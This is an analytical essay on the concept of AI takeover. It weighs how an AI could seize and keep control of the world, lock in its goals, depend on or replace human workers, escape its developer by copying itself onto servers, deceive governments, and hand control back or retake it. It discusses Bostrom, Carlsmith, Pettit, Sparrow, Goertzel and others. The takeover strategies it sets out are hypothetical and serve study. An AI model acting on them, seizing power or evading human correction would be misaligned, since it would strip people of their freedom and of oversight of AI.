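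Cotra and Lee disagree partly about robots. Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because they have bad brains, which AI progress should improve. Lee thinks their bodies are also a long way behind ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when it is cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Even with a working prototype, he would expect it to take 10 to 20 years to produce hundreds of millions of cheap robots that were easy to repair.

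Lee also doubts that AIs would know enough. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because much of what the workers knew was never written down. Cotra replies that companies will have good commercial reasons to train AIs on this work, and that very capable AIs could learn the rest by trial and error. She adds that superintelligent AIs might skip humanoid robots and design tiny machines that replicate themselves, as bacteria do.

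I think Lee's point about repair is a good reason to expect delays, but his experience is of companies run by people. It is weaker evidence of how quickly an AI could build robots if it commanded the whole world's industry and didn't have to make a profit. Both forecasts are also individuals' judgements rather than results from a model that others could check.

A takeover depends on how much the AI's position would suffer in the meantime. Cotra's post allows that AIs might take over and keep "robust control" while people still did essential physical work. This seems right. Dictators depend on other people to grow food and repair tanks, yet some have ruled for decades. It is hard for enough of those people to stop working at the same time.

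The number of people an AI needed would therefore affect whether it could stay in control. Cotra suggests that a large AI civilisation might eventually need only thousands of humans, who would wear cameras on their heads and take instructions from the AI through earpieces. Lee thinks it would need far more, possibly tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, for example, somebody has to be at that mine. He also hopes that people wouldn't put up with this arrangement.

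An AI could guard a few thousand workers in one compound fairly easily. Tens of millions of workers spread across every country would be much harder to watch, and a strike by a small fraction of them might shut down something vital. But if the AI needed only a few thousand people and they all refused to work, it could not replace them unless it had kept others alive. Either way, the AI would have a strong reason to become self-sufficient, so that people could no longer threaten it by withholding their labour.

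### Singletons and the argument for lock-in

An AI that dealt with all of these threats would be close to what Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory.

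A singleton could be a democratic world republic, or a friendly superintelligent machine that enforced a few background rules and went almost unnoticed. An AI that took over the Earth would not necessarily be a singleton. Bostrom says a world government would not count as one if independent space colonies were within reach, because it would not be the highest authority in its neighbourhood.

Bostrom thinks a singleton, once formed, "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. He also notes that a badly run state today may lose people to emigration, fall behind its competitors or suffer an invasion. A bad singleton would face none of these pressures, because there would be nobody outside it.

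Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could let some institutions and values last for an extremely long time. MacAskill illustrates the argument with a single power that dominates the world and wants to enforce a constitution forever. The power trains an AGI to enforce the constitution, then gives it command of the police and the army. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, in many places so that no single disaster can destroy them all. As the working AGIs learn and change, the power reloads the original to check that they still have their original goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution.

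An AI that seized power for itself could preserve its goals by copying itself, whereas a human ruler would have to train another system to share theirs. But an exact copy is no more capable than the original. If the AI needed a smarter successor to deal with a rival or a new kind of problem, it would have to give that successor the right goals, and the AI would have gained power because humans had failed to do this. It might well be better at the task than we are, but it would still have to choose between the risk of falling behind and the risk that its goals would change as it improved itself.

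Checking against the original has a similar difficulty. The original AI would need to learn what had changed since its time, just as James Madison, if he could be consulted today, would need to learn about satellites before he could say whether a rule about them was faithful to the Constitution. Always letting the original decide might leave the AI with judgements that no longer suited its circumstances, but letting newer versions overrule it could allow their goals to drift.

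Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. This definition doesn't require anything to stay the same, so lock-in is different from stable control. An AI might rule for a million years while its values changed so much that its seizing control settled very little else. Or it might be destroyed a week after setting up a constitution that lasted a million years. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether any particular ruler does.

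### How long is very long?

One objection is that nothing so far has lasted like this. Empires fall, and religions and legal systems change beyond recognition. MacAskill replies that we know some of the reasons, and that advanced technology may remove them. Rulers die and can't determine what their successors will value. New inventions, natural disasters and foreign enemies upset their plans. An AI needn't die, could copy its values exactly, and might have no foreign enemies. Eventually it might have invented everything there is to invent, so no new invention could surprise it.

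MacAskill also compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always comes to rest. This only shows that a long period of change can end. A roulette ball stops because of friction, so we would need to know that something similar slows change in history. His list of causes is better evidence, although it can't include causes that nobody has thought of.

The AI wouldn't need permanent control at first. MacAskill describes a world government that is very likely to keep power for 10 years, uses those years to secure another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". An AI that still depended on human workers might follow the same path, with robots replacing more of the workers at each stage.

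An AI is much more likely to keep control for a very long time if its risk of losing power falls over time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an AI has a 5% chance of losing power in each decade. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Suppose instead that it has a 5% chance of losing power in each stage, where the first stage lasts 10 years and each later one lasts twice as long as the one before. The first *n* stages last 10 × (2ⁿ − 1) years in total, and the AI keeps power through all of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. Twenty-seven stages take more than 1.3 billion years, and its chance of getting through them is about 25%.

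So the argument depends on whether the risk *per year* keeps falling. People who point to the collapse of past empires are in effect assuming that it won't fall by much. MacAskill thinks it could fall very fast, since each period of security gives the ruler time to remove threats that might have ended the next one. I think he is right that this could happen, but it would be hard to keep the risk to 5% per stage in the later stages. In the last of the 27, the AI would have to get through some 670 million years with no more total risk than it faced in its first decade.

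Technically Exists' *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), a post on a personal blog, objects to Bostrom's claim that a singleton could prevent any threat to itself. Some threats may eliminate a singleton whatever it does, although it might be able to delay them. If such threats exist, no singleton literally has the first of Bostrom's two powers. Control could then not last "perpetually", but it could still last a very long time. With a fixed one-in-a-million risk of losing power each year, an AI would stay in power for about a million years on average.

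Some supporters of the lock-in idea have admitted that the case for it is incomplete. Holden Karnofsky had relied on it to argue that this could be the most important century in history, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he listed it among the weakest points of that argument and called his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill is also not confident that the events he describes will happen, but he thinks they are likely enough to plan for.

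### An AI that could leave

MacAskill rejects defining a locked-in state as one that nobody can escape, because that definition excludes some of the cases he most wants to include, in which the people in power could change society but never do. He also notes that a global dictator might later choose to give up power.

An AI's position could be stable in two ways. It is stable against others if nobody else could end it, and stable under the AI's own choices if the AI would not end it. If nobody could remove an AI but it might choose to give up control, its position would be stable only in the first way. If an AI was determined to rule forever but people could unplug it at any time, its position would be stable only in the second way, and its control would not last long.

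An AI can be in control even if it might later choose to step down, as long as others can't remove it. If it decides to step down and does so as planned, it has set a goal and achieved it, so by Chin and colleagues' definition it was in control until the end. But predicting whether an AI will still be ruling in a century requires considering both whether others could remove it and whether it would want to stay. If there is a 99% chance that nobody could remove it and an independent 50% chance that it would want to stay, the chance that it will still be ruling is about 50%.

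MacAskill gives two reasons to expect most rulers to stay in power. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and a dictator needn't listen to anyone who might change his mind. The first reason applies to an AI unless it wants someone else to be in charge or has a goal it can achieve once and then stop pursuing. The second is less certain to apply, because an AI might keep considering arguments against its own rule even if nobody presses them.

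An AI might also lose the ability to give up control, because the safeguards that protect its position from others could stop it from acting on a change of mind. For example, it might regularly reload its original version to check that its goals haven't changed. If it later concluded that people should govern themselves again, the original version, which wanted to rule, would treat this as the kind of change it was meant to catch. The AI's copies might then restore the old goals before it could act.

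The AI could design the safeguards to allow such a change. But then people who could never have defeated it might be able to persuade it to give up control, and it would be hard to say whether they had removed it or it had stepped down.

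## Has an AI that could take over already done so?

An AI might be able to seize control of the world but never do it. According to what could be called the capacity view, such an AI has already taken over, because everyone else's future depends on what it chooses.

The clearest statement of this view is a short reply in the LessWrong thread *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms*. In that thread, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked how an AI on an internet-connected computer might come to control substantial physical resources. One commenter asked when such an AI would count as having taken over, and imagined an AI that secretly decides public spending. Three quarters of people want more money for proposal B, the AI wants more for proposal A, and A gets the money. The AI gets its way on every such decision. It makes sure that a vocal minority always supports it, and almost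 everyone dismisses people who suspect it as crackpots.

Under the test proposed in the reply, an AI has taken over if it can divert all the world's production to making paperclips, whether or not it does. Being able to get a paperclip subsidy passed isn't enough.

The reply gives no argument for "even if it doesn't", but one is easy to supply. Suppose an AI could turn every bakery into a paperclip factory but chooses not to. The bakeries still make bread only because the AI lets them. Nobody could stop it if it changed its mind, so whether people have bread depends on the AI as much as it would if the AI ran the bakeries itself.

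By this test, the AI that decides public spending has probably not taken over. It needs a sizeable minority to support each decision, and it would struggle to find one that supports closing all the bakeries. This result is slightly odd, because the AI can overrule the majority on every spending question that comes up.

The test also requires more than the ability to destroy. Another commenter quoted a line from the novel *Dune*, "He who can destroy a thing, controls a thing," and imagined an AI that hides deadly pathogens around the world and blackmails everyone into obeying it. Someone else pointed out that Stuxnet, a computer worm, allegedly ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges but didn't give anyone the power to make Iran's nuclear programme build weapons for them. An AI with the pathogens would have a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) because it could kill everyone, but it could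 make people produce paperclips only if they believed its threat and preferred obeying to dying.

### Measuring control by what would change

A different reply to the same question treated control as a matter of degree. We measure an agent's control over something by comparing what we would expect to happen to it under each decision the agent might make. Your hand will almost certainly go up if you decide to raise it and stay down if you decide not to. A prisoner has less control over his body by this measure, because his decisions make less difference to what his body does.

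Suppose that 1% of the world's steel goes into paperclips. If an AI could raise the expected share to 90% by deciding to, its decision would make a difference of 89 percentage points. An AI that could only win a subsidy might raise the share to 1.2%, a difference of 0.2 points. The AI that decides public spending would score high for public spending and low for steel. These scores describe its situation better than a yes-or-no answer.

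The measure ignores accidental influence because it uses expectations. A man's choice of coat this morning may affect next month's weather, but nobody could predict how, so his choice leaves the expected weather unchanged.

We can say that an AI controls the world only if it has high scores across most of the things people care about. A high score in one area is not enough, because a bus driver who could steer off a bridge has enormous influence over whether his passengers survive the journey but no say in where they work or whom they marry.

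We would also have to choose which decisions to compare. A reliably kind AI might be able to close the bakeries but never decide to. It has a great deal of control over bread if we include that decision, but much less if we include only decisions it might realistically make. The capacity view requires including decisions the AI would never make, and political philosophy offers a reason for doing so.

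### Why a kind master is still a master

Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a tradition of thought about freedom that goes back to ancient Rome. According to his *Domination and Subordination* (2026), one agent dominates another in a choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

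Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets her say what she likes at election time. She can do so only because the employer permits it, so on Pettit's account she isn't free in that choice. A Roman slave with an easy-going master was unfree for the same reason. Pettit thinks such domination is clearly objectionable when it affects someone's basic liberties, such as where to live and whom to associate with. An AI that could disempower everyone could presumably interfere with all of these.

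Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's account to superintelligence. He starts from a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that if we are lucky, the machines might "keep us as pets". Sparrow replies that the pets of kind owners are still pets. He argues that citizens can be free under a powerful government if it has to justify itself to them and they can ultimately overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, at least if it were as capable as those who worry about it suppose, so they would live as they wished only as long as it let them.

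A legal right to switch the AI off would not solve this problem. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) argues that a formal override is not enough if people cannot use it in practice. It also cautions that Pettit's theory was not built for an agent that far outperforms the people contesting its decisions, so applying it to superintelligence probably requires new theoretical work.

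Bales makes the closest link to takeover in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He thinks AI systems with enough capability and enough control of armies and economies would plausibly dominate humans "in the potential sense", even if they never exerted that control. But he uses "takeover" to mean AI systems actively seizing power and disempowering humanity in the process. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the republican idea of freedom to criticise AI that people already use, which is a different subject from takeover.

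Philosophers have applied Pettit's idea to very powerful AI, but none of these works claims that an AI takes over merely by being able to. Anyone who uses his idea to defend the capacity view has to add that dominating everyone amounts to taking over.

Pettit also requires a dominator to know about its power. If an AI could break into every military network but did not know it could, it would not dominate anyone on his account. The paperclip test has no such condition, although it would be easy to add one.

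### Having control and being able to get it

The opposing view is that a DSA only gives an AI the option to take over, which it may decline. On Carlsmith's account, whether an AI that could take over does so depends on how it makes choices, and the purpose of alignment is to get those choices right. If being able to take over already counted as a takeover, alignment could not prevent a takeover by an AI that had this ability.

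The way we talk about coups supports Carlsmith here. An army that could depose the president but obeys him has not staged a coup, and Powell and Thyne would not list the case in their data even as an attempt.

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "could". Someone who knows French could speak it now, even if they are silent, while someone who has never studied it could speak it only after learning. An AI in a controlling position has the first kind of ability, because it can already decide what happens. An AI with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) may have only the second.

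Two hypothetical AIs could both have a DSA while only one has a controlling position. The first already runs the world's factories, power stations and weapons, which would obey it over their owners if the two disagreed, but it has never given an order that the owners disliked. The second runs nothing important but could break into all these systems and defeat anyone who fought back. It is reasonable to say that the first AI is in control but isn't using its control, while the second would still have to win a war to gain control.

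Pettit similarly distinguishes an agent's having the power to interfere with you from the possibility that some agent will gain that power. Only the first is domination. He puts an agent that would need more resources before it could dominate you in the second group. The AI that would have to win a war seems to belong there, but whether it got the resources would depend only on its own choice. You are already at the mercy of a mugger who only has to pick up a stone, but probably not of one who would have to spend a year recruiting a gang.

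The capacity view is therefore plausible if the AI would have to do almost nothing before it could give orders, but much less plausible if it would first have to carry out a long campaign, even one that was certain to succeed. The same applies to an AI that has handed control back but could retake it.

### The aligned AI as a usurper

Suppose engineers build an AI that could overpower humanity but wants only to help and does what people ask. On the capacity view, it took over as soon as they switched it on. The same would be true of any AI that powerful, whether helpful or murderous, so calling something a takeover would no longer distinguish what most people hope for from what they fear.

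A defender of the capacity view can reply that this is the right verdict about human freedom. Sparrow thinks the arrival of a superintelligence would be disastrous for our freedom even if it were friendly. He admits that the case of an AI guaranteed never to want to harm us pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but concludes that we would still be unfree because the AI could harm us if it wanted to.

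Sparrow would accept an AI designed so that it could never want to act against our interests, but he doubts that it would be a genuine agent. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, points out that you are probably incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and you are still an agent. This seems right, although being unable to want one thing is a smaller restriction than being unable to want anything contrary to human interests. Sparrow also doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, and Luck's example doesn't address that doubt.

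In his main reply, Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence would dominate us but denies that this has to be bad. He first notes that Sparrow's argument would apply equally to God, whom nobody could overthrow either. People who want God to exist must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. This argument does not work against a republican who would be happy to do without God.

Luck also imagines a future in which technology has made humanity so decadent and fearful that people decide to attack every alien civilisation that has superintelligent AI or is close to it. They destroy or dominate all other sentient life unless their own AI is able to act against their interests, in which case it stops them. Luck thinks the future where the AI stops them is better, even though that AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want optimal freedom, meaning as much as we can have while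 leaving room for someone to interfere for the right reasons.

He supports this with Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should have some power to dominate their children, since removing it entirely would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. Luck grants that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are. Humanity also might never outgrow a superintelligence the way children outgrow their parents' power. The alien case is stronger because it involves adults doing something terrible. It shows that freedom can be worth giving up, which is compatible with Sparrow's claim that we would be giving it up. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

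Sparrow and Luck agree that humans would be unfree, so much of the "usurper" verdict holds. But a usurper takes a throne, and a child who inherits one has usurped nothing, even though he may have just as much power over his subjects. If people knowingly built an AI they could never overrule, they would have given up their freedom without the AI taking it from them. We can therefore accept Sparrow's conclusion about freedom and still deny that there was a takeover.

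Consent might even make the AI's power legitimate. Bales borrows an example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their agreement and for their benefit. He thinks she doesn't disempower them. But a player who changes her mind can leave the team. People who had consented to an unbeatable AI could not leave its control, and their grandchildren would be under it without having consented.

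### Four ways that AIs could be able to take over

The capacity view is easiest to state for a single AI, but the ability to take over may belong to a group. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive strategic advantage (DSA).

An AI agent has a *unilateral* DSA if its attempt to take over would succeed without help from other AI agents. A system that could disable every army and every rival AI by itself would have one. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share an origin and are working towards the same results in the world. The copies of Stalin in MacAskill's example would be separate agents, because each would want power for himself. If an agent has a unilateral DSA, it is a definite candidate for having taken over on the capacity view. Whether it holds a controlling position still depends on how much it would have to do first.

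In a *coordination* DSA, a set of AI agents are able to work together and would succeed in taking over if they did. For example, one AI might guard the world's computer networks, another might run its armies, and a third might watch the other two for signs of misbehaviour. The three could take over together, but none could do it alone.

Carlsmith thinks such arrangements will be hard to avoid, because people may need powerful AIs to keep other powerful AIs in check. Suppose people bring in three AIs to restrain a fourth that could have taken over alone. If all four could conspire, then on the capacity view the safety measure has replaced a takeover by one AI with a takeover by four. This is awkward for the capacity view, because people are presumably safer when all four AIs would have to turn against them.

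Pettit denies that people who merely might band together against you already dominate you. In his example, the hostile racists who fill a café dominate a customer who walks in if each knows that the others would back him up in taunting her or telling her to leave. If they would all support one another but don't know it, they don't yet dominate her. On this view, a coordination DSA doesn't always involve domination, because three AIs might be able to conspire without any of them knowing whether the others would join. If each did know, the group would dominate people, though no single member would.

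Carlsmith points out that groups of humans may already have something like this ability. The world's soldiers could probably disempower everyone else if they acted together. Hardly anyone would say soldiers have taken over the world, and Pettit's condition helps to explain why, since a soldier in Peru has no reason to think soldiers in Norway would join him.

The other two types don't require the AIs to work together. In a *short-term correlation* DSA, humans would lose power if enough AIs each grabbed some of it within a short period. For example, if a war broke out, AIs in several countries might each take the chance to seize a port, a bank or part of a power grid. Or one AI might rebel and others might join in, hoping for a share of the gains. Carlsmith thinks this type is harder to avoid than a coordination DSA because cutting off communication between the AIs would not be enough.

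A *long-term correlation* DSA is the same except that the grabs for power can be further apart. In Carlsmith's example, one AI escapes from its developer and copies itself onto server farms in one country. Six months later another AI, which may have no information about the first, does the same in a second country. If such escapes continue and people can't contain them, people eventually lose power. Carlsmith thinks this type is easier to avoid than the short-term one because people have more time to deal with each escape before the next.

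In either correlation case, nobody holds a controlling position before the AIs act, and perhaps nobody would afterwards. The AIs might be fighting one another, each holding a few server farms or a port. Carlsmith admits that "DSA" is a stretch here, because the AIs need not be following a common strategy. People do not depend on a single will, so Pettit's account gives no reason to say that the AIs as a group dominate anyone. On the capacity view, there is nobody who counts as having taken over. Such cases are closer to humans losing power without anyone gaining it.

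### How likely does success have to be?

So far "could take over" has meant that an attempt would succeed. Carlsmith calls this a simplification, since any attempt has some probability of success. There may be no moment when an AI first gets a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), because developers might build a series of systems, each more likely than the last to succeed if it tried.

Suppose four successive systems would have a 5%, 30%, 70% and 95% chance of succeeding if they tried to take over. We might say that a system "could" take over if it would probably succeed, which is first true of the third, or if its chance is at least 90%, which is true only of the fourth. Both rules are easy to apply, but nothing about the systems gives us a reason to prefer one.

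One could also ask how likely success must be before a system would attempt a takeover. Suppose the system values success at 100 and failure at 0. An attempt with probability *p* of success then has an expected value of 100*p*, and the system will try if this exceeds the value it places on not trying. The table compares a system that is badly off and values not trying at 20 with a contented one that values it at 80.

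| Chance of success | More likely than not to succeed? | At least 90% likely to succeed? | Would try if not trying is worth 20? | Would try if not trying is worth 80? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No | No | No | No |
| 30% | No | No | Yes | No |
| 70% | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 95% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the last two columns has a real threshold, but it depends on what the AI wants. Two systems with the same 70% chance fall on different sides of it, so we can't use it to determine which systems are *able* to take over.

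In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith argues that classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI's decision whether to try becomes much more complicated. The same assumption makes the capacity view look simpler than it is, because if every AI had either almost no chance of success or a near certainty of it, it would hardly matter how high a chance we required before saying that an AI could take over.

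The AI's own estimate may also be wrong. A system with a 95% chance of taking over might estimate its chance at 30% and never try. It is unclear whether such a system would dominate anyone on Pettit's account, since it would know that it had some power but not how much.

The proposal to measure control by what would change handles these cases better than the paperclip test does. Attempts by the four systems would raise the probability of AI control by up to 5, 30, 70 and 95 percentage points respectively, and we can report those figures without deciding which systems "could" take over. Domination can also come in degrees. Luck quotes Pettit as saying that freedom from domination varies in both intensity and extent, so a republican could say that people become less free with each new system.

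Looking for the first system that "could" take over might also lead people to neglect weaker ones. Suppose fourteen systems try independently to take over, each with a 5% chance of success. Few people would say that any one of them could take over the world, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51%.

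## What if an AI takes over and then gives control back?

Suppose an AI seizes control of the world in March. It commands the armies, sets the taxes and overrules every government until June, and nobody has a realistic chance of removing it. Then it returns control to the governments it displaced and never interferes again. If a takeover requires control that lasts for, say, a year, this AI never took over, even though it decided almost every important matter while it was in control.

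Now suppose that a second AI seizes control in the same way, against the same opposition, and keeps it for a century. In April the two AIs are equally powerful and have done the same things. If only the second one took over, the difference between them is the choice to keep control or give it back, which neither has made yet. A fatal gunshot wound is worse from the start than one a man survives, but in April the first AI's position is no weaker than the second's.

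Defining "stable" as able to survive likely challenges from others solves this problem, since an AI can hold such a position and still choose to give it up. But whether this counts as a takeover still depends on how the AI's control ends.

### Five ways for an AI's control to end

In a hand-back, an AI that has seized control voluntarily returns it to humans. In the simplest kind, the AI remains able to retake control. For example, it might give back the ministries and the missile codes but keep copies of itself running on servers that nobody else can reach, so that it could take over again within the hour.

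An AI might instead destroy that power before it leaves. It would have to delete itself and every copy, or leave people with defences good enough to beat it. Scrapping its weapons would not be enough, because it would still know how to seize the world.

Another AI might set the length of its rule in advance, for example by announcing on the first day that it will leave after two years. Or it might intend to rule forever and then change its mind. Whatever its reason for leaving, it might either keep or destroy its power to return.

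Finally, people or rival AIs might remove the AI from power. That doesn't count as giving control back, even if the AI signs a surrender, because they took control from it.

Writers on AI takeover have not said which of these cases count as takeovers, so the verdicts in the table are inferences from the three views. Under the position view, an AI counts in the table as having taken over if others could not have ended its control soon, whether or not it kept control.

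| How control ends | Act view | Position view | Capacity view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI hands control back but could retake it | Takeover, now over | Takeover; arguably not over if retaking control needs only an order | Takeover, and it continues |
| The AI destroys its power, then hands control back | Takeover, now over | Takeover, now over | Takeover until the AI destroys its power |
| The AI leaves at the end of a fixed term | Takeover if it seized control; none if people installed it | Takeover if nobody could have ended the term early | Takeover until the AI can no longer stay or return |
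| The AI changes its mind and leaves | Takeover, now over | Takeover, now over unless it could easily return | Takeover for as long as the AI could return |
| Others remove the AI | Takeover, now over | Failed takeover if removal was likely all along | Takeover until others could remove it |

The act view gives almost the same answer in every row because the seizure has already happened by the time control ends. It therefore doesn't distinguish an AI that gives control back voluntarily from one that is defeated. On the capacity view, a hand-back makes no difference if the AI could easily retake control, even though people would have their parliaments and courts again. But that is a real change, just as a prisoner on parole is freer than he was in his cell, though not fully free, because his officer can recall him at any moment.

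### Can an AI give back control that it never had?

An AI can freely hand back control of the world only if it has that control. So giving control back later is no reason to deny that the AI took over.

The argument works only if the AI gives control back "freely", meaning that it could have kept control if it had wanted to. A general who seizes the palace and announces that he is returning power to the people once troops loyal to the government have surrounded it is not giving up power freely, because he was about to lose it anyway.

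An AI might also pretend to give back something it never had. Suppose it falsely convinces every government that it commands their missiles, and they obey it for a week before it "returns" the missiles to them. The AI did have the governments' obedience that week, but one successful test launch would have ended it by showing that they still controlled their missiles.

Giving control back doesn't show how long the AI could have kept it. An AI that gives control back after an hour did have control for that hour, but it might have lost it in the second hour anyway.

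So a free hand-back shows that the AI had a controlling position, if "free" means that it could have kept deciding what happened despite opposition. But this is close to true by definition, because having that ability is nearly what "a controlling position" means. The argument corrects a mistake about what a hand-back implies, but it doesn't help us find out whether a particular hand-back was free. For that we would need to know which rivals the AI faced and what it depended on, just as we would if it had stayed in control. We couldn't rely on the AI's own account, because an AI that expected to lose would have good reason to present its retreat as generosity.

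### Who rules when someone can take control back?

Thomas Hobbes considered a similar problem about kings in *Of the Several Kinds of Commonwealth by Institution*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). Some kings held power only for life, and Roman dictators only for some months. Hobbes decided whether such a ruler was really the sovereign by looking at what happens when the ruler's rule ends.

Hobbes says that if some person or assembly can choose the next ruler after a temporary king, they had the sovereignty all along, because nobody has the right to give what he has no right to possess and keep. The temporary king was therefore only their minister. If the king may appoint his own successor, he is a hereditary king rather than an elective one. If nobody has the power to choose a ruler after him, he was an absolute sovereign from the moment of his election.

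Hobbes is writing about rights, and an AI that seized the world would presumably have no right to it, though it could still give control back. To apply the test to AI takeover, we have to ask who is able to take control rather than who has the right to. If an AI put presidents and judges back in office but could retake control whenever it liked, they would be its ministers. An AI that people could recall whenever they liked would be their minister, however many decisions it made for them.

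Hobbes makes a similar point about succession. Even when a subject has the job of choosing the next ruler, the choice is really the sovereign's, because the sovereign can take that job back whenever he likes. This supports the capacity view's conclusion that an AI that hands back control still has it if it can retake it.

But Hobbes reaches such clear answers partly because he thinks sovereignty is indivisible, so somebody must have all of it. If we don't accept this, we could say that after the AI gives control back, people control their ordinary affairs and the AI controls whether they keep that control. If the AI never intervened for two hundred years, we would learn very little about how anyone lived by calling every parliament in that period its minister.

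Hobbes was also wary of temporary rulers. He says that assemblies in great danger need to appoint dictators or protectors, whom he calls "temporary monarchs", and that these have taken power from assemblies more often than regents have taken it from infant kings, though he gives no figures. Still, a fixed term does little to limit a ruler if only that ruler can enforce it.

### Can an AI bind itself?

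An AI that wanted to give up control for good would have to make sure that it couldn't reverse the decision. Lawyers have long argued about whether a sovereign can do that. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Answers to the self-test questions* explains that, on the orthodox view, the British Parliament can make or repeal any law but can't prevent a future parliament from doing the same.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of unlimited power. A sovereign with *continuing* omnipotence is unlimited at every moment, so it can never bind its later self. A sovereign with *self-embracing* omnipotence can set limits on itself that bind it afterwards. Each idea is consistent, but no sovereign can have both kinds of power at once. On Hart's account, the kind a legislature has depends on what the officials of its legal system accept as law.

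If an AI's control were continuing, it could never complete the second kind of hand-back in the table, because it could always break a promise to stay away. If its control were self-embracing, it could permanently destroy its own power.

For an AI, making the handover binding is mostly an engineering problem. Parliament can't give up its power to legislate, and an AI may find it just as hard to forget how it broke into the world's networks. It could delete itself, but people would have to take its word that no copy survived. It would be more convincing if it repaired the weaknesses it had used and gave people the means to defeat it. People would then depend less on its promise, because they could enforce it.

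### The AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) makes the best-known proposal for temporary AI rule. He suggests building an AI about as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, and giving it worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. This "AI Nanny" would block dangerous technologies while people worked out how to reach a good "Singularity", in which AI goes far beyond human intelligence. He chose the name because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then goes away.

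After at most 200 years, Goertzel's Nanny would be programmed to pass its power to a smarter AI rather than to people, so the transfer falls outside the definition of a hand-back. By Hobbes's test, a Nanny that chose its own successor would be a hereditary monarch. Goertzel seems to expect humans to use the time before the transfer to decide what should come next, which would give them a say in the choice. But the Nanny would still have to carry out the transfer, and nobody could force it to.

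Unlike parents, who can dismiss a nanny they hire, the humans who put the AI nanny in charge under Goertzel's plan would be supervised by it and couldn't dismiss it.

Goertzel calls the 200-year term somewhat arbitrary. If people still hadn't solved the hard problems by the end of it, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, or giving it a more sophisticated condition for leaving. If they solved them after 20 years, he accepts that they would have to wait another 180, although a mandate to leave "within" 200 years would seem to allow an earlier exit. The abstract of his journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also allows for a Nanny that would forestall the Singularity "eternally", and such a Nanny might never have an occasion to leave.

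Whether the Nanny's rule would begin with a seizure of control depends on who installed it. Goertzel thinks the world's most powerful governments might cooperate to build it, or one party might install it without asking anyone else. If governments cooperated, there would be no seizure and so no takeover on the act view, although the Nanny might end up with exactly the same power. If one party acted alone, there would be a seizure, but at first the Nanny's builders would carry it out.

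Two of the Nanny's other goals would soften its rule. It would have a strong inhibition against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misunderstood its goals. If both goals worked, people would have something close to a veto, but they would have no way to enforce it independently of the Nanny's goals. Goertzel acknowledges this weakness. He answers "Oops" when he imagines someone asking what would happen if a human spotted a fatal flaw shortly after launch, when it was too late to undo the mistake.

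*Nanny AI*, a wiki entry on the proposal, reports an objection by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They suggest that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of programming a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably respects human values. Goertzel thinks the Nanny would be much easier to program, because it wouldn't have to keep its goals intact while making itself vastly more intelligent.

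The objection is especially serious for the promise to leave. That promise is one more goal the builders have to specify correctly, and they might not discover a mistake in it until the day the Nanny was due to go. Goertzel replies to a different worry, that the Nanny would become selfish once it had power. He says that power corrupts humans because of human psychology, and that an AI built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. His reply does not address the risk that the Nanny faithfully pursues the wrong goal, and he admits that specifying the goals precisely is a tough problem with no perfect solution.

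### Pivotal acts

Some people hope that an AI could make the world safe without governing it. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In one of its examples, an AI uploads fifty human researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, which would give each of them more than 800 years to work on alignment in a single month. An AI that did this and then stopped would have greatly changed the future without governing anyone.

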